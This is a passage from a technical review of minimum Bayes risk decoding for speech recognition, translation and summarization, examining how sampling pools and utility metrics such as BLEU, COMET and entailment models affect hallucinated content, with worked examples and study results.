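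AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, was the exception. With noise as loud as the speech, the error rate rose from 38.0% with beam search to 56.8% with MBR decoding. Many AMI clips contain only a word or two, such as "yeah" or "hmm". Jinnai found that MBR decoding was much worse on utterances shorter than six words and about equal to beam search on longer ones. BLEU is a likely cause, since it counts matching runs of up to four words and treats "yes" and "yeah" as a complete mismatch. When every candidate scores close to zero, the choice among them is nearly arbitrary. However, Jinnai compared other utility functions only on LibriSpeech, not on AMI, and there they performed about as well as BLEU.

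None of these figures measures hallucination separately from other errors. An invented sentence raises the word error rate, but so does a misheard name or a dropped "the". Jinnai's other two measures score closeness in meaning and overall quality, and neither separates invented speech from ordinary mistakes. On AMI, the meaning score got slightly worse and the overall quality score got slightly better. Invented speech could have contributed to the AMI result, because a ten-word invention in place of a single "yeah" counts as a 1,000% error on that clip, but word error rates alone can't establish whether it did.

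Whisper rarely invents speech on the kinds of recordings where MBR decoding did well. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, searched several collections for clips on which Whisper got stuck in a repetition or wrote words although a separate detector found no speech. The search flagged 2.94% of clips from AMI, but these were recorded with distant microphones, while Jinnai used headset recordings. It flagged 0.05% of clips from VoxPopuli, a collection of parliamentary speeches on which MBR decoding lowered the error rate from 11.7% to 9.8% in Jinnai's tests, and 0.01% from a collection of read speech similar to LibriSpeech. Gains on recordings with such low rates must come almost entirely from correcting misheard words.

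### Invented speech over silence and music

Whisper most often invents speech when nobody is speaking. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of background room noise and 600 clips of music, all of which should have produced blank transcripts. The model wrote words for 61.9% of the noise clips and 97.0% of the music clips, and it produced at least a punctuation mark for every clip.

The text Whisper invents for audio without speech is far more repetitive than detached translations. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files without speech, and it produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%, and the ten most common outputs accounted for over half. Barański and colleagues attribute many of the phrases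 to Whisper's training on video transcripts.

If many samples for one clip repeat the same invented phrase, MBR decoding could select it. Suppose 40% of the outputs for a silent clip are blank and 60% contain invented speech. If the utility function gives 1 to a pair of blank transcripts, each blank scores 0.4. If the inventions are all different, with an average similarity of 0.1, each scores only 0.06 and a blank is selected. But if every invention is "thanks for watching", each scores 0.6 and that phrase is selected. BLEU would make this worse. It counts matching words, and a blank transcript has none, so the blank outputs would score zero however many there were.

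It is not yet known how repetitive the samples for one clip are. Barański and colleagues counted repetition across different files, using one output per file. When they cut or extended a file, only 18% to 31% of the resulting hallucinations matched the original one, which suggests that the wording is fairly unstable. Jinnai tested on recorded speech and Zolkepli used greedy decoding, so neither measured how MBR decoding handles silence.

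Wider beams increased invented speech in this setting too. Barański and colleagues added non-speech sounds before and after clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Their detector, which looked for repetitions and stock phrases, flagged 19.5% of the transcripts with a beam size of one and 28.2% with a beam size of five. In a later test with new sounds, a program that removed non-speech passages before transcription reduced the share of flagged transcripts from 21.3% to 0.2%.

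## How the pool is drawn

MBR decoding returns a supported output only if the pool contains one and the scores rank it first. The way a system draws the pool affects both, and a method that suits one condition can be poor for the other.

### Separate candidates and pseudo-references

Drawing more samples quickly raises the chance that the pool includes a supported output. If a share p of a model's outputs is supported, n independent samples include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even when p is 0.1, 16 samples include a supported output 81% of the time and 64 samples 99.9% of the time. Ranking is harder, because the pseudo-references have to reflect how often the model produces each kind of output.

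*Quit While You're Ahead* (2026) and *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) note that using the same samples as candidates and pseudo-references is still common. However, Eikema and Aziz argued in their 2021 paper that finding a good candidate and estimating its expected utility are independent problems. In their translation experiments, a system with 1,005 candidates and 100 pseudo-references scored higher in every language pair than the best shared-set system, which used 405 samples, and it made fewer comparisons.

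In *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024) varied the candidates and pseudo-references separately to see what each role requires. They drew 100 of each for each of 1,000 news sentences and used COMET22, a neural translation metric, as the utility function. They first compared drawing methods by the oracle score, the score of the best candidate in the pool. They then fixed the candidates and changed only the pseudo-references. The table shows the English-to-German results. Ancestral sampling is plain random sampling at a temperature of one, and nucleus sampling is another name for top-p sampling.

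| Drawing method | Oracle score as candidates | MBR score as pseudo-references |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral | 86.32 | 87.51 |
| Beam search list | 89.32 | 87.40 |
| Epsilon, cutoff 0.02 | 89.47 | 87.74 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.6 | 89.12 | 87.57 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 89.04 | 87.82 |

Beam search produced nearly the best candidates but was the worst source of pseudo-references. Ancestral sampling produced by far the worst candidates but better pseudo-references than beam search. The choice of pseudo-references changed the final score by only 0.42 points, and even the worst choice beat ordinary beam search, which scored 86.13. COMET22 was both the utility function and the evaluation metric, so these results show how well each pool serves that function and don't measure hallucinated content.

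Evidence on factual errors comes from summarization. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, first used the same samples as both candidates and pseudo-references. On XSum, a collection of one-sentence BBC summaries, their combined factuality score rose as the set grew from 4 to 32 samples and then fell. When they kept 16 candidates and added more pseudo-references, factuality improved on both datasets. Using a separate set of epsilon samples as pseudo-references was almost always better than reusing the candidates.

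### What each method puts in the pool

Ancestral sampling draws each token from the model's full distribution, which includes many improbable tokens. In *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023) show one step of a translation where only five of 32,000 tokens had a probability above 0.02. The rest had a combined probability of 21.4%, so about one draw in five would have picked one of these unlikely tokens. Even if the chance of a bad token were only 2% at each step, 45% of 30-token outputs would contain at least one. Many of these errors will differ between samples, which helps MBR decoding reject them, but they leave fewer error-free candidates to choose from.

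Truncation removes much of this noise, but top-k sampling keeps the same number of tokens however concentrated the probability is. Nucleus sampling keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated, but in one example from Freitag and colleagues it had to keep almost 400 to cover 90% of the probability. They prefer epsilon sampling because it excludes every token whose probability is below a fixed cutoff.

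Truncation can also remove correct content. Suppose a correct but unusual name begins with a token that has a probability of 0.015. In 64 attempts, ancestral sampling would have a 62% chance of producing that token at least once. Epsilon sampling with a cutoff of 0.02 would never produce it, so the name could not enter the pool through that token.

For translation, the benefit seems to outweigh this drawback. Freitag and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per sentence, used BLEURT as the utility function, and had professional translators mark errors in the selected translations. Each major error added five penalty points, and most minor errors added one. From English into German, MBR decoding averaged 1.04 points with epsilon sampling, 1.16 with ancestral sampling and 1.25 with nucleus sampling at a temperature of 1.5. Beam search averaged 1.36 and a human translation 0.55. Epsilon sampling also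 did best in the other three translation directions. The scores combine all kinds of translation error, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from removing hallucinations.

The best temperature depends on the size of the pool. Freitag and colleagues found that low temperatures worked better with few samples, when most candidates need to be good, and higher temperatures worked better with many, when the pool can include some poor candidates as long as it also has a few excellent ones. At a temperature of two, however, epsilon sampling produced the highest BLEURT score of any setting (79.6, against 78.6 at a temperature of one), but the human error score worsened from 1.04 to 1.26. A more varied pool is more likely to contain an output that the utility function scores too highly.

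Beam search lists contain probable outputs that vary little. Eikema and Aziz compared 100 candidates from each of three methods, using 1,000 ancestral samples to estimate the candidates' expected utilities. Ancestral candidates ranged from very poor to very good, while nucleus sampling and beam search gave mostly good ones. However, the beam search list contained many poor translations from English into Nepali, for which the model had little training data.

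In summarization, the source of the candidates sometimes mattered more than the selection rule. Soetedjo and colleagues scored summaries with FIZZ, which splits a summary into small facts and checks them against the article. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, MBR decoding raised the score of epsilon-sampled summaries from 39.4 to 47.3. But a version of beam search that encourages variety scored 68.4 on its own, and applying MBR decoding to its candidates lowered the score to 60.6. On XSum's validation articles, MBR decoding with epsilon samples scored slightly higher than that beam search, 26.2 against 24.8. Comparing MBR decoding only with a single random sample can therefore make it look better than it is.

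### Which distribution the pseudo-references should match

Eikema and Aziz recommend ancestral samples as pseudo-references because these samples give an unbiased estimate of expected utility under the model, while nucleus samples and beam search lists give biased estimates. Yet in the experiment by Ohashi and colleagues, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 produced better pseudo-references than ancestral sampling in all four translation directions. The two findings are compatible because the goal is to estimate expected utility under the human distribution. If a model's improbable tokens are mostly noise, removing some of them can bring the pool closer to what people would write.

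Ohashi and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how unusual a human translation was among 100 pseudo-references, using its average utility-based distance from the nearest 50. Across six ways of drawing pseudo-references, sets closer to the human translation usually gave better results, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.94 depending on the language pair. When they averaged over all 100, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.37, probably because a few extreme outputs distorted the average. Some very bad pseudo-references apparently do little harm if enough of the others are close to a good answer.

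### Weighting outputs by their probability

The model-based version of MBR decoding by Jinnai and colleagues replaces sample counts with the model's own probabilities:

score(h) = sum over distinct r in the pool of P(r | x) × u(h, r)

In the earlier example of five sampled translations, weighting the three distinct texts by their counts gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Weighting them by the model's probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Jinnai and colleagues compare the two sets of weights by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence is 0.808 for the counts and 0.693 for the rescaled probabilities. They prove that no weighting of the same texts has a lower divergence than the rescaled probabilities.

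The error in expected utility is provably at most the maximum utility times √(2 × KL divergence). With a maximum utility of one, the limits in the example are 1.27 for counts and 1.18 for probabilities. The error can't exceed one anyway, so neither limit is informative for such a small pool. In experiments, counts needed about twice as many samples as probabilities to reach the same divergence. On German–English translation with epsilon sampling, probability weights raised the BLEU score from 32.79 to 34.09 with eight samples, but only from 35.77 to 35.86 with 256.

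The weights often made results worse with small pools of ancestral samples. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) help explain this in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*. The correct weight for a sample is its probability under the model divided by its probability under the sampling method. Model-based weights are therefore correct if every text in the pool was equally likely to be drawn. Ancestral sampling already favors probable texts, so when the pool contains few duplicates, the weights favor those texts a second time.

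Probability weights also favor short outputs. On XSum, the selected summaries shrank from 87% to 78% of the length of the human-written ones and overlapped less with them. Multiplying each weight by a factor that grows with length largely corrected this. On a task of writing short restaurant descriptions, model-based weights lowered the BLEU score from 22.30 to 16.07 with 64 samples. Jinnai and colleagues suspect that the samples for this task were too poor for the method to work.

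Model-based weighting is risky for hallucinated content because a single bad output can have an unusually high probability. Suppose 10 of 100 samples are identical copies of the source sentence, with a probability of 0.1, and the other 90 are different translations with a probability of 0.0001 each. Counting gives the copy 10% of the total weight. Model-based weighting gives it 92%, because the 90 translations have a combined probability of only 0.009. This brings back the problem MBR decoding was supposed to avoid, which is selecting a bad output because it is the most probable one.

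### How quickly the estimate improves

The error in an average over random samples shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Suppose the difference in utility between two candidates has a standard deviation of 0.1 across pseudo-references. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.05 with 4 pseudo-references, 0.025 with 16 and 0.0125 with 64. A true lead of 0.03, like the one between headlines with right and wrong numbers in the earlier two-group example, would often be hidden by this error with 4 pseudo-references but rarely with 64.

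Ichihara and colleagues prove a similar result for the whole method. They define regret as the expected utility of the best possible output minus that of the selected one, with both averages taken over the human distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 3 × √(log(1/δ) / n) + (36/n) × √(d × log d) + 2W

Here n is the number of samples, d is the number of dimensions in the vectors that represent texts, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the human distribution and the model's. W is the smallest average distance that probability must move between texts to turn one distribution into the other, where similar texts are close together. For large n, the first term shrinks more slowly than the second, so the estimation error is of order 1/√n. Doubling n cuts this error by about 30%, and quadrupling n halves it.

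The theorem assumes that utility lies between zero and one and equals the inner product of two vectors of at least four dimensions, one for each text. COMET and several other strong translation metrics don't have this form. The theorem also assumes that replacing a reference with a similar one changes the utility only slightly, and that the samples are random draws from the model. One step of the proof holds only if the best possible output is among the candidates, so the theorem doesn't cover the risk that the pool contains no supported candidate.

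At practical pool sizes, the limit is too loose to use. With 100 samples, vectors of 768 dimensions and δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.52 and the second about 26, although regret can't exceed one. The second term alone stays above one until n passes about 2,570. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the limit to be tight. The theorem is useful because it gives the rate at which the first two terms shrink as n grows, while 2W stays the same.

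Changing the temperature adds another term to the limit, for the distance between the model's original distribution and the adjusted one. By this formula, the change can only weaken the guarantee, yet Freitag and colleagues found that low temperatures helped with small pools. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that the adjustment moves the model closer to the human distribution. Ichihara and colleagues note that a more detailed analysis might improve the formula.

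### Bias and diversity

Kamigaito and colleagues divide the error differently. Let qᵢ be the quality that people would assign to candidate i, uᵢⱼ its utility against pseudo-reference j, and ūᵢ its average utility over all pseudo-references. The estimation error is the average of (qᵢ − ūᵢ)² over all candidates, and it equals bias minus diversity:

- Bias is the average of (qᵢ − uᵢⱼ)² over all candidates and pseudo-references. It measures how far the individual scores are from human judgment.
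- Diversity is the average of (ūᵢ − uᵢⱼ)². It measures how far the individual scores are from their own average.

For example, a candidate might have a true quality of 0.7. If two pseudo-references score it 0.5 and 0.9, each is wrong by 0.2, so the bias is 0.04. The diversity is also 0.04, and the error is zero because the two mistakes cancel. If both score it 0.5, the bias is still 0.04, but the diversity is zero and the error is 0.04. Averaging helps only when the pseudo-references are wrong in different directions.

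Adding random noise to the scores increases their diversity, but it also moves them away from human judgment, which increases bias. Kamigaito and colleagues prove that bias and diversity share a common term, which makes it difficult to raise diversity without affecting bias. When bias is zero, every score is correct, so there is no diversity.

One study compared five ways of drawing pseudo-references for translation, summarization and image captioning, and used human-written references to approximate the bias. On every dataset but one, ancestral sampling had the highest bias and top-k sampling the lowest. No method gave the best results in every case. Ancestral sampling sometimes did better than methods with lower bias because its scores were more diverse. Beam search lists had the least diversity.

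A smaller error can lead to a worse choice. If every candidate's score is too high by 0.2, the squared error is 0.04 but the ranking is still correct. A much smaller error can change the winner if it affects only the top two candidates. The decomposition also applies to a fixed set of candidates, so it doesn't show how to draw a pool that contains good ones.

Kamigaito and colleagues link diversity to the diminishing returns of larger pools. With ancestral pseudo-references on XSum, the BERTScore of the selected summaries rose from 54.2 with 4 pseudo-references to 55.2 with 8, but only from 56.0 with 32 to 56.1 with 64. Their theory predicts steady but shrinking gains if the samples are independent once the correct answer is known, which isn't the case when samples tend to repeat the same mistake.

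### A false date in 70% of samples

Suppose a model answers a question about a date with a single token, giving the same false date in 70% of samples and the true date in the other 30%. With exact match as the utility function, MBR decoding returns whichever date appears more often. The table shows how often it returns the true date, both in this case and with the two percentages reversed.

| Samples | Correct if the true date has 30% | Correct if the true date has 70% |
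|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 11 | 8% | 92% |
| 21 | 3% | 97% |
| 101 | 0.001% | 99.999% |

Drawing more samples reduces the sampling error, as the theorem implies. The standard error of the false date's estimated share falls from 14 percentage points with 10 samples to 5 with 100, which only makes it clearer that the false date is more probable under the model. The remaining error is the gap between the model and the truth. If competent people would always give the true date, and replacing one date with another counts as a distance of 1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.7. The last term of the limit is then 1.4, so the limit allows complete failure at any sample size.

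The decomposition leads to the same conclusion. The false date has a true quality of 0, but its utility is 1 against 70% of the pseudo-references and 0 against the rest. In a large pool, its bias is 0.70 and its diversity is 0.21, which leaves an error of 0.49 that only a change in those shares can reduce.

Adjusting the sampling doesn't solve the problem either. A temperature of 0.5 raises the false date's share to 84%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 60%, but the false date keeps its majority because temperature doesn't change which of two tokens is more probable. Truncation removes the less probable token first, which here is the true date. Ten samples at the original temperature include the true date at least once 97% of the time, but MBR decoding with exact match will usually reject it.

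## What the utility function can and cannot detect

The wrong casualty count barely lowered the warehouse headline's score when the utility function was word overlap. A utility function suited to removing hallucinated content would heavily penalize a wrong number, a wrong name, a negation or an unsupported sentence, and hardly penalize a change of wording.

### Word and character overlap

Overlap measures such as BLEU, chrF and word-overlap F1 count the words or characters that two texts share. The table shows how six candidates score against an example pseudo-reference, "the clinic in Bern treated 40 patients in March". Precision is the share of the candidate's words that appear in the pseudo-reference, recall is the share of the pseudo-reference's words that appear in the candidate, and F1 combines the two.

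| Change | Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | the clinic in Bern treated 90 patients in March | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Wrong name | the clinic in Basel treated 40 patients in March | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Negation | the clinic in Bern never treated 40 patients in March | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Added sentence | the clinic in Bern treated 40 patients in March. two of them died | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
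| Omission | the clinic in Bern treated 40 patients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Paraphrase | in March 40 people received treatment at the Bern clinic | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The paraphrase has the lowest F1 even though it is the only candidate that keeps the full meaning. The negation reverses the meaning but has the highest F1, because it adds one word and removes none. Character-overlap metrics have the same weakness and also give partial credit for a misspelled name, since most of its letters still match.

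Overlap works better across a whole pool of outputs than in this single comparison. A number or a name has few synonyms, so if most outputs have the right one, a wrong one matches almost none of them. But an unusual verb also goes unmatched, and it lowers an output's score about as much.

### Embedding similarity

Embedding methods use a neural network to turn text into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. BERTScore makes a vector for each token, pairs each token with its closest counterpart in the other text, and combines the similarities into an F-score. Other systems make one vector for each text and compare two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Either method should score "received treatment" and "treated" as close in meaning, which overlap metrics cannot do.

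The same tolerance can hide an error. "40 patients" and "90 patients" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors may be close, and "never" may have little effect on the score when it is only one token in ten. BERTScore can penalize an added sentence more easily, because the sentence's tokens have no close counterparts in the other text. A metric that represents the whole text as a single vector blends the addition with everything else.

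When MBR decoding uses cosine similarity and all vectors have length one, a candidate's average similarity to the pool equals its inner product with the pool's average vector. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) proves that the best possible vector is that average rescaled to length one. MBR decoding therefore selects the candidate whose vector points most nearly in the average direction, so a detail that barely changes the vector can affect the choice less than ordinary differences in wording do.

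### Learned translation metrics and the COMET study

A learned metric predicts the rating a human evaluator would give. COMET, released in 2020, encodes the source sentence, the candidate and the reference with a multilingual network, then passes the vectors to a second network trained on human ratings. An error that was rare in the training data, or that evaluators seldom penalized, may lower a translation's score only slightly.

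Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR decoding to find errors that translation metrics miss. They trained translation models between German and English and drew 100 random samples for each of about 2,000 news sentences. They selected translations with BLEU, chrF++ (chrF plus word matches) and two versions of COMET. One German sentence said a musician called Green left his band in 1970. The translation selected with COMET gave the year as 1980, although most of the samples had the right year.

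Amrhein and Sennrich used a program to compare the numbers in each translation with those in the source, then checked the mismatches by hand. With BLEU as the utility function, 4.4% of the numbers were wrong, compared with 4.6% for chrF++, 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for the 2021 version. Names showed a similar gap. On a 100-point score for matching the people named in the human translation, English–German output scored about 62 with BLEU or chrF++, and 54 and 53 with the two versions of COMET.

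On this test, beam search matched the source's numbers better than MBR decoding did with any of the four utility functions, even BLEU. The candidate pool probably contributed to MBR decoding's number errors, because random samples contain many improbable tokens.

Amrhein and Sennrich measured the effect of each kind of error by changing one detail at a time in a human translation and recording how far its average utility against the 100 samples fell. They added, removed or replaced a digit or letter, or replaced the entire number or word. The table shows the average drop. The rows use different scales, so the drops can only be compared within a row.

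| Utility function | Changed number | Changed name | Changed noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.05 |
| chrF++ | 1.32 | 2.31 | 1.41 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 |
| COMET, retrained | 0.393 | 0.343 | 0.337 |

With the original COMET, changing a noun lowered the score six times as much as changing a number. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, three times the drop from a changed number, so a translation with the wrong year can easily score higher than a correct one that is worded differently. Substituting an unrelated sentence lowered the score by 1.28 for translation into English and 1.56 for translation into German. MBR decoding with COMET could therefore reject a hallucination unrelated to the source but still select a translation with a wrong date.

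BLEU's better result does not mean that it gives extra weight to numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich suggest that the samples often translate a noun in several ways, so the original noun may match few of them and changing it lowers the score only slightly.

Poor pseudo-references explain only part of COMET's weakness. Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the test with beam search translations, scoring them against two human translations instead of the samples. COMET's penalties grew, but changing a number still lowered the score by only 0.068, compared with 0.360 for changing a noun.

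Amrhein and Sennrich then tried to fix this weakness by retraining COMET. They corrupted a number or name in about 61,000 translations, subtracted a fixed penalty from each one's human rating, and added these examples to the roughly 640,000 originals. With the largest of three penalties, errors in numbers and names lowered the score slightly more on average than errors in nouns, as the last row of the table shows. But replacing a single digit still lowered the score less than replacing a single letter in a noun. As a utility function, the retrained COMET matched numbers better than the original but worse than BLEU in both directions. Using a higher proportion of corrupted examples did not help. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the underlying encoder represents different numbers in very similar ways, and that later training cannot easily change this.

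### What later metrics changed

Overlap metrics and learned metrics miss different errors, so combining them is an obvious fix. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) lists inserted and deleted content among the errors COMET has trouble detecting, and tests several ways of combining COMET with overlap metrics. One merges the final scores, and another feeds the overlap scores into COMET's network as extra inputs.

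A later version of COMET is much more sensitive to small factual changes. *xCOMET* (2023) describes a metric that scores a sentence and marks the location and severity of each error. In tests on translations with deliberately inserted errors, it detected the vast majority and classed most as major or critical. Negations, wrong numbers and wrong names, which the 2020 version of COMET had penalized too lightly, lowered the sentence score by a median of around 20 points.

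Recent metrics still miss other errors. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, built 1,031 pairs of translations that differ by one error and 334 that differ by one harmless change. They standardized the score changes for each metric, so the results are better evidence of which changes lower a metric's score most than of whether the metric penalizes a given change at all.

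The 2022 version of COMET penalized turning a duke into a king about as little as removing a space from a romanized name. MetricX-24, a learned metric from Google, did best overall and heavily penalized wrong pronouns and missing objects. But it penalized a wrong title or tense only slightly more than the harmless changes, and it failed to penalize output in modern Chinese instead of English. xCOMET was also weak on titles, and on tense when it had a reference translation. The test had no category for wrong numbers, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the improvement on numbers.

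### Entailment models and language-model judges

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. As a utility function, it can return the probability that a pseudo-reference implies the candidate. A reliable model would give a high score to the paraphrase about the clinic and low scores to the wrong number, the wrong name, the negation and the added deaths. In principle, entailment suits the task much better than similarity does.

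Two accurate summaries of the same article rarely imply each other in full, because each includes something the other leaves out. If every pair scores close to zero, the utility function can't rank the candidates, which is also the problem with exact matching. Checking one claim at a time avoids this, because a summary with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim scores 0.9 instead of 0. Every score still depends on the entailment model's accuracy.

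A language-model judge receives both texts in a prompt and returns a rating. The designer can specify in the prompt that a wrong number is a serious error, which allows more control than a fixed formula does. Quinjica and colleagues tested GEMBA, which prompts a GPT model to rate translations. Its scores fell sharply for mistranslated words but much less for missing subjects and objects, and wrong tenses lowered them little more than harmless changes did.

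Judges can also favor longer or more elaborate answers, as Eikema and colleagues point out, and that would weaken the penalty for an added sentence. They also require a lot of computation, since comparing each of 100 outputs with the other 99 takes 9,900 judgments per input.

### Additions, omissions and the direction of comparison

An entailment model can give different results depending on which text comes first. It penalizes additions when it checks whether the pseudo-reference implies the candidate, and omissions when it checks the reverse. Similarly, precision penalizes additions and recall penalizes omissions. In the clinic example, adding the deaths lowers precision to 0.69 and leaves recall at 1, while dropping the month lowers recall and leaves precision at 1.

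Penalizing additions is the natural choice for removing hallucinated content, but on its own it favors outputs that contain very little information. The sentence "the clinic treated patients" has perfect precision against the pseudo-reference and would score higher than a complete, accurate answer in slightly different words. A recall-based utility function has the opposite fault, because a long candidate can cover everything in the pseudo-references and add invented content without lowering its score.

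Standard MBR decoding compares in only one direction. It puts the candidate in the metric's slot for a system output and the pseudo-reference in the slot for a human reference. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, also compute the utility with the two texts swapped. They rescale the utilities to act as probabilities and combine four terms:

score(h) = sum over r of √[P(r | h)^α × P(h)^β × P(h | r)^γ × P(r)^δ]

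P(h | r) is candidate h's share of all candidates' total utility against r, and P(r | h) is the corresponding share with h and r swapped. P(h) and P(r) are prior weights for the candidate and the pseudo-reference. The exponents control how much each term counts.

The product of P(h | r) and P(r) is proportional to the ordinary utility, so standard MBR decoding needs only those two terms. Sakai and colleagues represent standard decoding by setting γ and δ to 1 and the other exponents to 0. An exact representation would require both exponents to be 2, because taking square roots before adding can change which candidate is selected.

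Sakai and colleagues varied each exponent from 0 to 2 on 12 translation test sets. Putting more weight on the swapped comparison lowered scores with BLEU and chrF, and also with COMET once the weight exceeded a small value. With BERTScore, more weight usually raised scores up to an exponent of about 1.25. BERTScore gives the same value in both directions, so this improvement must come from the rescaling, not from new information about omissions. The patterns were similar in summarization and image captioning.

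Exponents chosen on one year's English–German test set raised the chrF score on the next year's set only slightly, from 50.05 to 50.18. Each experiment scored its outputs with the same metric used to select them, and none counted unsupported content. Whether a two-way comparison removes more unsupported content is therefore still untested.

### Length and common words

The balance between precision and recall also affects the length of the selected outputs. Müller and Sennrich compared several utility functions on Azerbaijani–English translation, where the human translations averaged 15.5 tokens. MBR decoding averaged 13.0 tokens with a version of chrF that favors precision, 14.4 with BLEU and 15.9 with a version of chrF that favors recall. It averaged only 14.2 tokens with the harmonic mean of the recall-heavy score in both directions, which should have removed the length bias.

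A bias toward shorter outputs can look like an improvement in factual accuracy, because an output that is 16% shorter has less room for unsupported claims, even if each claim is no more reliable.

A metric that recognizes synonyms could reduce MBR decoding's preference for common words, because it need not penalize "physician" when most outputs contain "doctor". It would not help with a rare name or an unusual fact, which has no synonym in the pool.

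### Over-optimizing one metric

Every utility function gives some bad outputs scores that are too high. MBR decoding searches the pool for the highest average score, so it is likely to select those outputs. Müller and Sennrich saw a mild form of this: they could raise any of their evaluation scores by choosing a closely related utility function.

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) compared gains in metric scores with human judgment. They sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and selected among them with many different metrics. Using MetricX-23 as the utility function lowered the average MetricX-23 error score from 1.58 for greedy decoding to 0.66. These translations also scored better than the greedy ones on several other neural metrics, but chrF fell from 57.2 to 50.3.

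Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Selection with a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding, and selection with MetricX was significantly worse from Chinese into English. Accuracy got worse in most language pairs. In Chinese user reviews, for example, selection with MetricX lowered the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36. In English–German user reviews, however, the accuracy error score fell from 2.32 to 0.89.

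One error came from a customer's account of asking a seller whether an order had shipped. The seller's reply meant "not yet, it can go out this afternoon". MBR decoding with either MetricX or xCOMET selected a translation in which the seller did not have the item in stock. The raters gave this translation 10 points for inaccuracy and the greedy translation none. MetricX scored the wrong translation as clearly better than the greedy one, and xCOMET gave it a perfect 1.000. A metric that is sensitive to errors inserted into test sentences can evidently still fail to detect an invented explanation in a natural one.

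These results conflict with earlier human evaluations, including the one by Freitag and colleagues in which MBR decoding beat beam search. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the earlier gains came largely from fluency and style, where current models have less room to improve. The raters preferred even Gemini's greedy translations to the human references in all six language pairs.

The study also casts doubt on the common safeguard of selecting outputs with one neural metric and evaluating them with another. Metrics trained on similar human ratings can make the same errors. Many gains that MBR decoding shows on automatic metrics may therefore overstate the real improvement, particularly when the evaluation metric closely resembles the utility function.

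### Combining metrics

Kovacs and colleagues reduced the problem by combining metrics with different weaknesses. Each metric ranks all 128 candidates, and the system returns the candidate with the best average rank. Ranks put the metrics on a common scale, so a metric with large score differences can't dominate. If two metrics rank a candidate first and two others rank it 90th, its average is 45.5, and it loses to a candidate that all four rank 20th.

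The best combination included overlap measures, learned metrics and source-based metrics. Human raters judged its translations significantly better than greedy ones, and it came first in five of the six language pairs. In the example of the undelivered order, it avoided the false claim about stock because other metrics gave that translation low scores. But averaging cannot catch an error that all the metrics miss. It also cannot catch one that most pseudo-references contain, unless a source-based metric outweighs the rest.

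Meta uses a simpler combination in a system that drafts interpretations of regulations. Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, define the utility of two outputs as

u(h, r) = α × cosine(h, r) + (1 − α) × ROUGE-L(h, r)

The cosine compares sentence embeddings from DRAMA, an openly available model. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Fang and colleagues set α to 0.6 in public tests and 0.65 in production, so the embedding similarity has the larger weight.

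In the clinic example, suppose the candidate with the wrong number has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the pseudo-reference, and the paraphrase has 0.95. Their ROUGE-L F1 scores are 0.89 and 0.21. With α at 0.6, the combined scores are 0.94 and 0.65, so the embedding reduces the paraphrase's disadvantage but doesn't remove it. The candidate with the wrong number falls only 0.056 short of a perfect score of 1. Most of that penalty comes from ROUGE-L, so the overlap term is still useful, though crude.

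### Pools with several valid kinds of answer

A utility function can recognize every factual error and still choose badly when valid answers take different forms. Eikema and colleagues, whose example was the reply that mixed router repairs with a message to the shop, propose three changes that make MBR decoding compare like with like:

- A cut-off replaces every utility below a threshold with zero or a small constant, so distant outputs have little influence on the ranking.
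- Clustering groups the outputs by structure and runs MBR decoding within the largest group.
- Structure embeddings multiply each utility by the cosine between two vectors trained to represent features such as format, emotion or conversational purpose.

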